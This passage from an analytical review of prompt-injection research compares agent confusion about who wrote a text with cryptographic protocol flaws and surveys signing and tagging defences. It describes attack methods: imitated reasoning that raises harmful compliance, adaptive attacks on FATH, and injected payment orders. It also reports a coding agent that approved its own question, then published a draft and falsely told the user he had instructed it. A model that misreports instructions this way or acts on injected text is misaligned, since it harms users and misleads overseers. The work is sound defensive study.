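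Among framings that all contained a claim that the text came from the user, those with higher user scores succeeded more often, and the relationship persisted when Ye and colleagues controlled for the claimed role. This suggests that the score contains information that the wording of the claim doesn't, which counts against the simpler explanation that models obey the claim and the score merely reflects it.

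### Outside text taken for the model's own reasoning

Models can also mistake a stranger's text for their own reasoning, the reverse of Alice's mistake in a reflection attack. This may be worse than mistaking it for the user's text, because a model has to rely on its earlier reasoning. That reasoning would be of little use if the model re-examined every conclusion.

Ye and colleagues inserted text that imitated a model's reasoning into user messages. They tried 313 harmful requests from a standard test on six OpenAI models, which had complied with at most 4% of such requests under ordinary conditions. With the imitation reasoning added, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and the three GPT-5 models 17 to 52% of the time. They also tested the method on agents, using 100 attacks through a web page. A command alone succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts for every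 model except gpt-oss-20b, for which the rate was 26%. Adding the imitation reasoning raised the success rate to between 56 and 70%.

The added text might have worked because it was persuasive, rather than because the models mistook it for their own. To test this, Ye and colleagues replaced its arguments with absurd ones, and the success rate hardly changed (60%, against 63% with plausible arguments). They then kept the arguments but had another model reword them to remove the style typical of the target model's reasoning, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), their informal account of the work, adds that replacing one two-word phrase lowered the success rate by 19%.

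The probe scores changed in the same way. The imitation's reasoning score averaged 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning, perhaps because the imitation exaggerated the typical style. Rewording lowered the score to 29%, and the model's activations then mostly resembled those for user text. Across 626 attempts with and without the style, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest.

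This is the best evidence that style causes the failure, because the phrasing changed while the label and the argument stayed the same. It is not conclusive, since rewording a text can change more than how much it sounds like reasoning.

This confusion can happen without an attacker. According to Ye and colleagues, Claude has a known habit of writing text in its own output that sounds like a user's command and later acting on it as though the user had said it. An agent that needs the user's permission to delete files or spend money can, in effect, give itself that permission this way.

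### Misjudging the role or disregarding it

Ye and colleagues conclude that models fail to perceive roles, rather than perceiving them and disobeying the ranking. Their measurements show that style and labels have overlapping effects on the model's activations, and that the overlap is related to its behavior. It is less clear whether the model has also lost track of the true label.

A linear probe finds one set of weights that separates the labels on neutral web text. The model might also store the label in another way that style doesn't disturb and the probe doesn't use. Ye and colleagues claim only that the features for style and label are the same up to overlapping linear projections. Changing the label also lowered the user score in all four models, so the label had some effect.

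The method also works better for some roles than others. All four models tested separate user text clearly from assistant text, but fewer separate reasoning as well, and gpt-oss-20b, the model in the gardening example, is especially good at separating all five roles. The models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Outsiders can't probe the leading commercial models because a probe needs access to the activations, so the experiments on the GPT-5 models show only their behaviour.

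Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the role probe and four other methods to two further open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They compared 2,000 injections per model with 1,000 harmless inputs, and separated the injections that succeeded from those that failed. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen injection gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Three of the five methods illustrate the pattern:

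| Method | What it measures | Qwen, successful / failed | Gemma, successful / failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | how far outside text resembles system text | 0.822 / 0.631 | 0.802 / 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's task | 0.949 / 0.691 | 0.887 / 0.636 |
| PIShield | whether the input contains an injection | 0.637 / 0.898 | 0.821 / 0.980 |

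The role probe gave higher scores to the injections that worked, as the role-confusion account predicts. But Attention Tracker distinguished successful injections from harmless inputs better on both models, so the role score is not the best measure of whether an injection has worked. PIShield did better on injections that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and therefore to reject, while a subtler one may be harder to recognise and more influential.

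Their test supports Ye and colleagues only indirectly. They measured resemblance to system text, not user text, and they put the outside content in the user's message, so the test couldn't show whether models disregard a tool label. They also replaced some failed injections with stronger versions that succeeded (53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma). The difference between successes and failures may partly reflect wording, length or type of attack.

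Gupta and Tembey also cite results showing that a model can notice an injection and still go along with it. Dong and colleagues studied 634 turns in which their own probe had correctly detected an injection inside a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. In 47% of these turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend against it. Qin and colleagues trained a probe that, in six models, perfectly detected whether an injection was present. The same probe scored only 0.707 at predicting which injections would succeed, while one trained on the outcomes scored 0.953.

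So misjudging the role can't be the only problem. Still, recognizing that a text is suspicious is different from identifying who wrote it. A model may have learned to flag requests for passwords as likely attacks without identifying that a given request came from a web page. Neither set of experiments shows how often agents fail because they misjudge the role and how often because they disregard it.

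### What current injection rates measure

Developers now include results from injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. The results are usually attack success rates, meaning how often the model followed the injected instructions. These rates depend heavily on where the agent works and how many tries the attacker gets.

VentureBeat reports both effects for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attack had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate without safeguards would have reached 86% after only ten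 attempts. Some cases were evidently much harder to break than others, which a single average doesn't show.

Later models have done better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that this model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the document.

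A result of zero in 129 is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, it would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attackers also look for whatever works rather than choosing at random.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed more often when attacks came through outside content than when they came through the chat. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), it failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to attack other models. Instructions in content that an agent was processing succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The rates for two other versions, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%. The direct and indirect attacks were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison of labels. Even so,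 tool output is supposed to have the least authority, and a few per cent is a high failure rate for an agent that reads outside text all day.

None of these rates show whether a model has learned to go by the label. Ye and colleagues, using a distinction from Wang and colleagues, point out that a model can resist an injection in two ways. It can identify the text as coming from a tool, which would protect it however the attacker phrased the command, or it can recognise a kind of attack from its training, which leaves it exposed to new kinds. A test of familiar attacks gives the same score in both cases.

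An adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it, is more informative. Ye and colleagues cite research from late 2025 in which human testers who adapted their attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. They infer from this that the models had mostly memorised attacks. In their informal account, leading companies now test mainly with attacks that adapt or repeat. They also cite a May 2026 paper in which automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4, and they expect that skilled people would do better.

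Leading commercial models can now also mostly resist imitation reasoning. Ye and colleagues think these models have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, which would mean they still go by style. They infer this from the models' responses, since they can't probe the models. They consider such distrust a safety problem in itself, presumably because a model that doubts its own reasoning may also disregard sound conclusions.

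Ye and colleagues propose using role probes to test whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only adds to the attacks it recognises. The company that owns a model could measure the user score of commands in tool output before and after training the model against injections. If both the score and the injections' success rate fell, the model would probably have learned something about roles, which some researchers try to bring about by changing the model's design. If the success rate fell but the user score stayed at 80%, the model would have learned to refuse certain commands while its activations still resembled those for a user's request.

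## How closely does the agent's confusion match the protocol flaws?

A model that treats a stranger's sentence as its user's request seems to make the same mistake as the bank that credited Alice's cheque to Mallory. The mailbox example, in which a stranger sends an email telling the assistant to forward an invoice, shows how closely the two mistakes match.

The delivery is genuine in both attacks. Every signature that Bob checks is valid, and the assistant receives the email exactly as the stranger wrote it. Both attackers are also allowed to take part, since Mallory has her own certificate and anyone may send email to a mailbox.

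Neither attacker has to steal a secret, since Mallory never learns the key and the stranger never learns the mailbox password. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of multi-agent systems, lists stealing an agent's credentials separately from injecting text that steers an agent with legitimate permissions. Mallory can profit without reading anything, whereas the stranger wants a copy of the invoice, so the mailbox attack ends in a leak.

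The comparison assumes that the harm in both cases follows from a wrong belief about who sent the message. We can be sure of this with Bob, because his record names the wrong person. But a model may identify a command as an injection and follow it anyway, and then the comparison doesn't apply.

Krawczyk's consistency requirement compares the records of two honest parties, and the same comparison exposes the assistant's mistake. The owner knows that she asked only for a summary, but the assistant acts as if she had also asked it to forward an invoice. In misbinding, Alice and Bob hold the same key but disagree about who is involved, whereas the owner and the assistant disagree only about what she said. In Lowe's hierarchy, the assistant's mistake is a failure to agree on the data, while misbinding violates even weak agreement.

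### Credit and responsibility

Another difference is that misbinding attributes an honest party's message to the attacker, while prompt injection attributes the attacker's message to an honest party. In Abadi's terms, Mallory wants credit for Alice's cheque, whereas the stranger wants the owner to be held responsible for the order, so that the assistant carries it out with the owner's authority.

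| | Misbinding | Reflection | Injection in the mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the message | Alice | Alice | the stranger |
| Whom the recipient takes for the author | Mallory | Bob | the owner |
| What the attacker needs | a certificate of her own | control of the network | an email address |
| What the attacker gains | credit for Alice's message | a false sign that Bob is there | use of the owner's authority |

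Protocol designers have long guarded against the assistant's error. Krawczyk calls a signed Diffie-Hellman exchange in which neither party confirms the key badly authenticated, but Abadi judged it good enough for assigning responsibility. Mallory can use it to take credit for Alice's messages, but she can't make her own orders appear to come from Alice, because she can't sign as Alice. Abadi also observed that designers seemed to agree that a protocol should at least establish responsibility, since access control depends on it. An agent that obeys the stranger therefore lacks the more basic of the two guarantees.

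Another of Abadi's examples is a closer match. Alice chooses a key, encrypts it together with her name under Bob's public key, and sends it to him. Anyone could have made this message, since anyone can encrypt with Bob's public key. Abadi concludes that Bob can't hold anybody responsible for what he then receives under the new key, although he may have grounds to give Alice some credit for it. A sentence in an email that claims to come from the owner proves just as little about who wrote it. Bob should refuse to delete a file on the basis of such a message, but a model may accept the claim.

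The direction of the mistake also determines who is harmed. On Abadi's file server, misbinding mainly harms Mallory herself, but when the assistant wrongly holds the owner responsible for the stranger's order, the owner is harmed despite having done nothing.

### When an agent's own words come back

In a reflection attack, Alice mistakes her own message for someone else's. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, models made the opposite mistake and took a stranger's text for their own reasoning. But agents also make Alice's mistake, sometimes without an attacker.

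For one of his protocols, Abadi assumes that both parties can recognise and ignore their own messages. This isn't a safe assumption for an agent. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding agent for the five worst errors in a draft article. The agent listed five typing errors, told itself that they were intentional and that it should publish, and then published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied that he had given the instruction. On another occasion, it asked whether to continue a search for flights and answered its own question in the user's voice.

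In a follow-up that April, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer collected similar cases from other people. In one, the agent asked whether it should commit its work, then treated its own question as approval. Dwyer suspected that the application was labelling the model's internal text as the user's. Readers then reported similar behaviour with other models and interfaces, often when the conversation had nearly filled the context window. These anecdotes show that the confusion happens, but not how often, or whether the model or the application causes it.

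In other cases, the application is clearly responsible. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, many applications have a model summarise the earlier turns and then continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Every time, the application inserted the summary as a user message. It therefore labelled the model's words, some of them copied from strangers' documents, as the user's.

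Access-control theory has a relation that describes what went wrong. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, base their theory on principals and on which of them "speaks for" which. A channel speaks for Alice if her authority backs every message on it. Abadi gives two rules for this relation:

- If Alice says that a channel speaks for her, then it does.
- If a channel speaks for Alice and carries a statement, then Alice makes that statement.

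Abadi adds that these rules make sense for responsibility but not for credit. Fei and colleagues point out that the model writing the summary only quotes the user, but the application lets the model speak for her without her consent. The application follows the second rule even though the user never did what the first requires.

They measured the consequences with Progent, a program that reads the user's request, writes a list of permitted tool calls and blocks all others. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about her spending in March, and a transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because her question doesn't require one. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's latest request and permits the payment.

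In a set of banking tasks, the new list of permissions named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 runs when the summary arrived as a user message, and in none of 28 runs when the same summary arrived as a tool result. Progent strictly follows the label, as developers want models to do, but this offers no protection if the application applies the wrong label.

The attacker's text doesn't have to contain an order. In another test, the user gave her landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which stated a different account. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed payment to the attacker's account, but permissions derived from the summary allowed it in 91% of cases when one model wrote them and 59% when a newer model did.

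These results depend on a change Fei and colleagues made to Progent so that it derives new permissions for each request. Progent's own integrations derive permissions once per session, from the first request, so a later summary can't alter them. But in sessions with two tasks, the agent finished only 7 of 60 second tasks with the original method, compared with 41 of 60 with the changed one.

Fei and colleagues distinguish this problem from role confusion, because here the label itself is wrong. They found other applications that mislabel text. The agent library smolagents presents tool results as user messages by default, and when Fei and colleagues combined it with Progent, the agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 of 16 runs. When Claude Code delegates work to a second agent, the first agent writes the second agent's first "user" message. Fei and colleagues also cite a Codex user's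 report of a summary that turned the assistant's own plan into the user's authorisation, and an OpenAI report from September 2026 about a model in training that wrote prompt injections into its own summaries.

One repair that works against reflection attacks is for each party to recognise its own messages, and Codex now has this kind of repair. Its reviewer, Guardian, compares the agent's actions with what the user authorised, and since 15 October 2026 it has attributed summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues altered stored summaries to include a fake payment order from the user. The earlier version of Guardian approved 5 of 33 payments to the attacker, and the later version approved none. The test is small, but we would expect this result if the label was the problem.

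### Exact checks and weighed cues

A protocol party can refuse to continue. If Alice looks for her name in the text Bob signed and finds Mallory's, she stops, however plausible the rest of the message is. A model has no such step, because it always computes a next token, and the label is only one influence on it.

The label does have some influence. Fei and colleagues gave an agent the same summary either as a user message or as a tool result. The tool result was placed between markers, with an instruction to ignore any orders inside them. The agent made the attacker's payment in 34 of 64 runs with the user message and in 5 of 64 with the tool result. That is a large improvement, but Bob's signature check would be worthless if it accepted 5 of every 64 forgeries.

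Fei and colleagues also prove a limit on any system that has only the text to go by, with nothing else to show who wrote which part. Suppose that the system must decide whether to allow a payment to the account named in a notice. Let p_L be the probability that it allows the payment when the landlord wrote the notice, and p_A the probability when an attacker did. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ D

Here D is the total variation distance, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the two writers' texts differ statistically. If D is 0.1, a system that allows 95% of payments to real landlords must also allow at least 85% of payments to impostors. If the attacker imitates the landlord perfectly, D is 0 and the system allows payments to both at the same rate. This is because the system's decision depends only on the text, so the two rates can't differ by more than D.

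A MAC escapes this limit because its tag adds something that the attacker can't imitate, however exactly she copies the wording.

The limit also helps to explain why models seem better at spotting injected orders than false facts. An order addressed to the model looks unlike anything in an ordinary notice, so D is large. In the tests by Fei and colleagues, when the attacker's account number came with an order, two recent models marked it as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. When it appeared as plain data, they mostly left it unmarked. Landlords' notices do contain account numbers, so little in the text looked suspicious.

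### Instructions that a stranger may give

A protocol can leave questions of authority to another part of the system, but an agent often has to settle origin and authority together. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a cooking assistant. If the user asks it to follow a recipe from a website, the assistant should obey the page's instruction to bake at 350°F but not an instruction about which of the user's payment methods to use. Both instructions have the same origin, a stranger's web page, and would have the same label.

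Abadi similarly notes that the author of a message need not be the one responsible for it. If you let a friend withdraw money from your bank account, you can take responsibility for the withdrawal. A user who says "follow this recipe" also delegates some authority but doesn't list its limits, so the agent has to infer them.

An agent can also identify a message's origin correctly and still obey someone who lacks sufficient authority. In another example from Siu and colleagues, a customer asks a service assistant to disregard the developer's rules and explain a secret pricing method. The customer did write the request, but customers can't overrule the developer.

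Siu and colleagues therefore define indirect prompt injection as occurring when an instruction from an untrusted source causes an action that does not serve the user's task. This definition correctly excludes the baking instruction. It also excludes the payment instruction, because they accept that paying in the specified way serves the task of buying ingredients. They still count that purchase as a security violation, because they hold that only the user may choose the payment method.

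Their overall formula for a secure action doesn't reflect this judgement. It requires the action to serve the task, and it requires every instruction behind the action either to come from a trusted source or to lead to an action that serves the task. Any action that meets the first requirement automatically meets the second, so the source makes no difference. The purchase would count as secure under the formula unless their rule about data flows blocked it. A definition that allows useful delegation has to specify which choices the user has delegated, and "serves the task" is too broad for that.

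### SQL injection and the confused deputy

Two older security problems offer different explanations of what goes wrong. The first is SQL injection, which gave prompt injection its name. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this comparison is dangerous. The centre published the article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, on its website in December 2025.

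In both SQL injection and prompt injection, an attacker's data ends up working as an instruction. David C's example of prompt injection is an applicant who hides an order to approve the application in a CV that a recruitment system will score. SQL injection can be repaired because a database treats commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token, and David C thinks prompt injection may never have an equally complete repair. Developers who expect one may build systems that depend on it. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many websites had the flaw, and safer defaults became common only after a decade of break-ins. David C warns that prompt injection could follow the same course.

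Labels do change what models do, as the test with the two forms of the summary shows, but models don't always keep data separate from instructions. David C therefore slightly overstates the problem in writing that a model makes no distinction between the two. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly describes models as treating all text in the context window as equally authoritative.

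The comparison with SQL has another weakness. Developers can make a database safe without knowing who typed the input, because the database never needs to execute any of that input as a command. The cooking assistant does need to follow some of the recipe's instructions, so separating instructions from data wouldn't be enough even if it worked perfectly.

David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem in 1988. His paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from the computing company Tymshare. A compiler, a program that translates other programs, had permission to write in its own directory to keep statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging information, and one user named the billing file. The compiler had permission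 to write there, so it overwrote the bills.

Hardy explains that the compiler had its own permission to write the statistics and the user's permission to write the debugging information, but no way to state which it was using. His solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user who wants debugging information has to supply a capability for the output file, and an ordinary user doesn't have one for the billing file.

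The mailbox assistant resembles the compiler in that a person who lacks a permission gets a program to use someone else's. But the compiler didn't misidentify anyone. The user was entitled to name an output file, and the compiler opened it with the wrong permission. The stranger isn't entitled to give the assistant any task. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of web pages that cause agents to leak data, puts the difference another way: in the classical problem, it is unclear which principal the deputy is serving, while with an agent, it is unclear what the principal intended.

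Researchers don't agree on whether prompt injection is a confused-deputy attack. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and *Delegation Without Trust* both treat injected text as a way to confuse a deputy. Siu and colleagues reserve the term for cases where a properly logged-in user gets the agent to do something the user may not do, such as list every employee's salary. By their definition, the stranger's email is not a confused-deputy attack.

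The confused-deputy explanation has the practical advantage of directing attention to what the agent can do. If the assistant could only read mail while preparing a summary, the order to forward an invoice would fail even if the model treated it as coming from the owner. David C recommends limits of this kind and cites the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

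But that rule requires the application to know who wrote the text. Capabilities also depend on origin, because the compiler has to use the permission that came from the person who named the file. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they describe as the first formal characterisation of freedom from such attacks in a programming language. They related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted results. The confused-deputy explanation therefore complements the one about mistaken origin. If the owner asks the assistant to send each invoice to her accountant, the assistant needs permission to send mail, and its safety depends on who supplied the accountant's address.

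### Agreement for an agent's actions

We can restate the protocol property of agreement for an agent. If an agent acts on an instruction it attributes to a principal, that principal must earlier have given this agent that instruction, for this task and with the same details, such as the recipient and amount. To rule out replays, one instruction must not justify more actions than the principal asked for.

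The forwarded invoice violates this rule because the owner never gave the order. The payment to the false landlord also violates it, because the owner asked the agent to pay her rent but gave a different account. The rule must be extended to cover the baking instruction, so that an agent may also follow someone else's instruction if the principal told it to follow that source and the action stays within what she delegated. Even then, agreement shows only that the principal gave the instruction or delegated the choice, not that she had the authority to do so.

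Checking the rule is harder for an agent than for a protocol. A protocol party commits to a run at a fixed step in its program, such as when Alice accepts a key after her checks succeed. An agent's tool call is just as easy to record, but it is harder to record which instruction caused it.

Siu and colleagues separate two pieces of information that a check would need: which inputs acted as instructions for an action, and where those inputs came from. Each is supplied by what they call an oracle, an ideal function that real systems can only approximate. An application can record the source of each input when it arrives, but which input the model acted on has to be inferred from the computation inside the model. If the owner and a stranger have both asked for the same invoice, the tool call may look the same whichever request the model followed.

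## Can instructions be signed or tagged inside a prompt?

A message authentication code (MAC) would mark the owner's instructions in a way no stranger could copy, so the model wouldn't have to judge them by how they read. But a MAC only helps if someone or something checks it. That takes an exact computation with the key, and nobody can rely on a language model to do that by predicting tokens. The proposals for putting authentication into the prompt therefore differ mainly in who or what does the checking.

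### A secret word for "delete"

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024), an early proposal, replaces sensitive commands with strings that hardly ever occur in ordinary language. In the paper's example, when the user asks an assistant to delete a file, an encoder changes the request to "toeowx this file" before it enters the prompt. The encoder doesn't process the emails and documents that the assistant reads, so a stranger's "delete" in them stays unchanged. The main model learns to turn "toeowx" into the real deletion command and plain "delete" into an error.

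The string works more like a password than a signature, although Suo calls this signing. A signature depends on the whole message, whereas "toeowx" is the same every time and covers the verb but not the file name. Its presence shows that whoever wrote the command knew the string, and Suo accepts that this protects the user only while the string stays secret.

The scheme also depends on two models. The encoder, ChatGPT-4 with a special prompt, has to recognise every way of asking for a deletion. It caught all the direct requests and 96.67% of the hints, such as a wish that a file would disappear. The main model then does the checking just by reading the prompt.

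Suo built the main model twice, once by prompting ChatGPT-4 and once by retraining the smaller ChatGLM-6B. Neither version carried out an unsigned command. ChatGPT-4 carried out every signed command, and ChatGLM-6B carried out 73 to 100% of them, depending on the phrasing. The attacks were plain requests for deletion, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker tried to change how the model treats the code word. The test was also small, with percentages that fit groups of 15 or 30 sentences.

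### Sorting answers by secret tags

Many defences tell the model to ignore any instructions in outside text. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FATH*, point out that an attacker can write the opposite, which leaves the model with two contradictory orders. They let the model respond to everything it finds, provided that it sorts its responses. For the mailbox assistant, this would work as follows:

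1. The owner asks for a summary of the day's mail. The application generates five tags with HMAC, a standard way to build a MAC from a hash function. (Krawczyk was one of its designers.) The tags are new for each request, so the stranger couldn't have known them when writing the email.
2. The application puts the owner's request inside the first tag and the mail, including the order to forward an invoice, inside the second.
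3. It adds a written policy that explains the tags, with examples of correct answers for mail with and without an injection.
4. The model reports whether the mail contains extra instructions. It then writes its reasoning inside the third tag, the summary inside the fourth, and anything it has to add about the invoice inside the fifth.
5. The application finds the fourth tag by a fixed rule, keeps the text inside it and discards the rest.

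If the model sorts correctly, its response to the stranger ends up in the discarded part.

Unlike an ordinary MAC tag, FATH's tags don't depend on the text they mark, because the application creates them before the answer exists. All five tags are in the model's context, and it can attach any of them to any text. A match on the fourth tag therefore proves only that the model labelled this text as authorised. The stranger doesn't need to learn the tag if the model attaches it to the wrong text, just as Mallory didn't need the key in the reflection attack.

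Wang and colleagues tested FATH on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and on GPT-3.5, with 100 cases for each of three kinds of injected task. Without a defence, the strongest standard attack succeeded 60 to 98% of the time. With FATH, no standard attack succeeded more than 10% of the time on Llama 3 or 2% on GPT-3.5. In a second test, with 510 cases in which an agent could do direct harm, no attack succeeded against either model when FATH was used. However, FATH lowered ratings of the answers from 8.31 to 6.73 out of 10 on Llama 3 and from 7.94 to 6.91 on GPT-3.5. Developers also have to write a new policy by hand for each application.

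They then removed parts of FATH to see which mattered, using GPT-3.5 and attacks adapted to the defence. The complete system stopped all of these attacks, but 6 to 18% succeeded without the secret tags and 34 to 56% without the written policy. So most of the protection came from the policy, which asks the model to behave in a certain way, and less came from the cryptographic tags.

### When the attacker knows the scheme

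Llama 3 did worse than GPT-3.5 against the adaptive attack, which succeeded 26 to 34% of the time on the first set of tasks. One might expect better models to solve this, because FATH relies on a model's ability to follow instructions. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, tried it with much newer ones. They designed two attacks specifically for FATH and measured how often the attacker's content reached the authorised answer:

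| Attack and injected task | GPT-5-Chat | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| First attack, answering a question | 33% | 22% |
| First attack, returning a web address | 5% | 42% |
| Second attack, answering a question | 54% | 49% |

The attacks could succeed even when the model detected the injection, because the model still put the attacker's content inside the authorised tag, and the parser was designed to accept content in that tag.

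Weng and colleagues, who were promoting a rival system, also report results that favour FATH. On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, standard injections hijacked GPT-5-Chat's tool calls in 69.4% of cases without a defence and in none with FATH. The tasks differ from those in the table, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a developer who had seen only the AgentDojo result would have been far too confident in FATH.

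Other defences that mark text inside the prompt have failed in the same way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examines Spotlighting, which marks trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against defences of this kind, but human testers found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets protected by nine set-ups, learning from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. Only a filter in the application's own code held, letting nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This supports moving the check out of the model, although a program can probably recognise a leaked secret more easily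 than it can recognise whose instruction an agent is following.

### Signatures that ordinary software checks

Later proposals do move the check. In Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, a gateway between the application and the model verifies a digital signature on each piece of the prompt. The application wraps every piece in a "fence" that states what kind of text it is and whether it is trusted, partially trusted or untrusted. The fence can also record the source and time. The signature is

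σ = Sign(SK, H(C ‖ M))

where SK is the private signing key, H is a hash function, C is the text, M is the information on the fence, and ‖ means joining the two. Changing either C or M makes the signature invalid, and the gateway then rejects the whole prompt. The model checks nothing. Written instructions tell it to obey only the trusted pieces.

In October 2025, Peh tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate restaurants from customers' reviews, some of which contained an instruction to output an absurdly high rating. The injections succeeded in 260 of 300 attempts without fences (94% on Claude and 79% on Gemini) and in none of 300 with them. Creating and checking the fences took about 2 milliseconds per request.

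This experiment can't show that the signatures helped. The fenced prompts also had trust labels and explicit instructions to treat untrusted text as data, and Peh didn't test those without the signatures. Since the model can't verify a signature, the labels and instructions probably account for the whole improvement. The signatures mattered in a separate test of a single case, in which an attacker's text contained a forged "trusted" fence and the gateway rejected it. Peh calls the results a proof of concept. Thoughtworks, the software consultancy where Peh works, supported the research.

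Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *A2AS*, describe a broader security framework in which "authenticated prompts" are one of five parts. Software computes a hash from a text's origin, content and other details, and places a short form of it in the tags around the text. If the hash doesn't match later, the application can reject the text and log the request. They compare this to signing requests with HMAC, which requires a secret key. (Without a key, anyone who altered the text could compute a new hash.)

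In one example from Neelou and colleagues, the application attaches a hash to a batch of emails that includes an injection. The hash is correct because the emails are exactly what the mail tool returned. To get the model to disregard the injection, the framework relies on separate written instructions to distrust outside text. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret such instructions differently and that small models may not be able to follow them. They report no experiment. The contributors come from Google, Amazon's cloud division and other companies, and the first two contributors also work at Wallarm, which sells security software.

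### Signing a chain of prompts

An agent writes many prompts of its own while it works on a request. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, sign each one and attach the signature of the prompt it came from, along with the text of the original request. Each prompt also carries a policy, and a new prompt can only inherit or tighten it:

- The allowed resources are those that the parent prompt, the tool and the organisation all allow.
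- The denied resources are those that any of the three denies.

Permissions can therefore only shrink along the chain, as in the signed delegation between agents. Software in front of each tool checks the signature and the policy before allowing a call.

They protect the agent's recorded history with a hash chain:

H_{n+1} = SHA256(H_n ‖ σ ‖ r)

H_n is the hash of the history so far, σ is the signature on the latest request, and r is that request's result. Changing an old entry changes every hash after it.

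In the mailbox example, the agent fetches the stranger's email with a properly signed request, so the email enters the chain as a genuine result. The chain would reveal any later change to the email, but the order to forward the invoice was there from the start. If the model follows that order and writes a new prompt to forward the invoice, the agent signs the prompt with its own key, and the check finds a valid signature and an unbroken chain back to the owner's request. Only the policy can then stop the invoice from leaving. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their method doesn't verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions. An optional layer uses a language model to score how far a prompt has drifted from the original request, but they treat the score as advisory.

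They report detecting 100% of attacks in six categories, with no false alarms. They don't give the number of attacks or name the models, so the figure is hard to interpret. Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security, and the implementation extends the company's platform.

### What a valid mark proves

| Scheme | Who creates the mark | Who checks it | What a valid mark proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-Prompt | a model that encodes the user's text | the main model | the writer knew the secret word |
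| FATH | the application creates the tags and the model attaches them | a fixed rule in the application | the model filed this answer as authorised |
| Prompt Fencing | the application | a gateway | a holder of the signing key gave this text this label |
| A2AS | the application | the application | the text hasn't changed since the application hashed it |
| Authenticated prompts | the agent's software | software in front of each tool | the agent issued this request under this policy |

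None of these marks proves that the owner wrote the instruction. In Peh's experiment, one key signed both the trusted instructions and the untrusted reviews. The signature on a review showed that the application had labelled it, not that a customer had written it. Peh recommends separate keys for different levels of trust in real systems. The owner could also sign her requests with her own key, so that a gateway could verify that they came from her.

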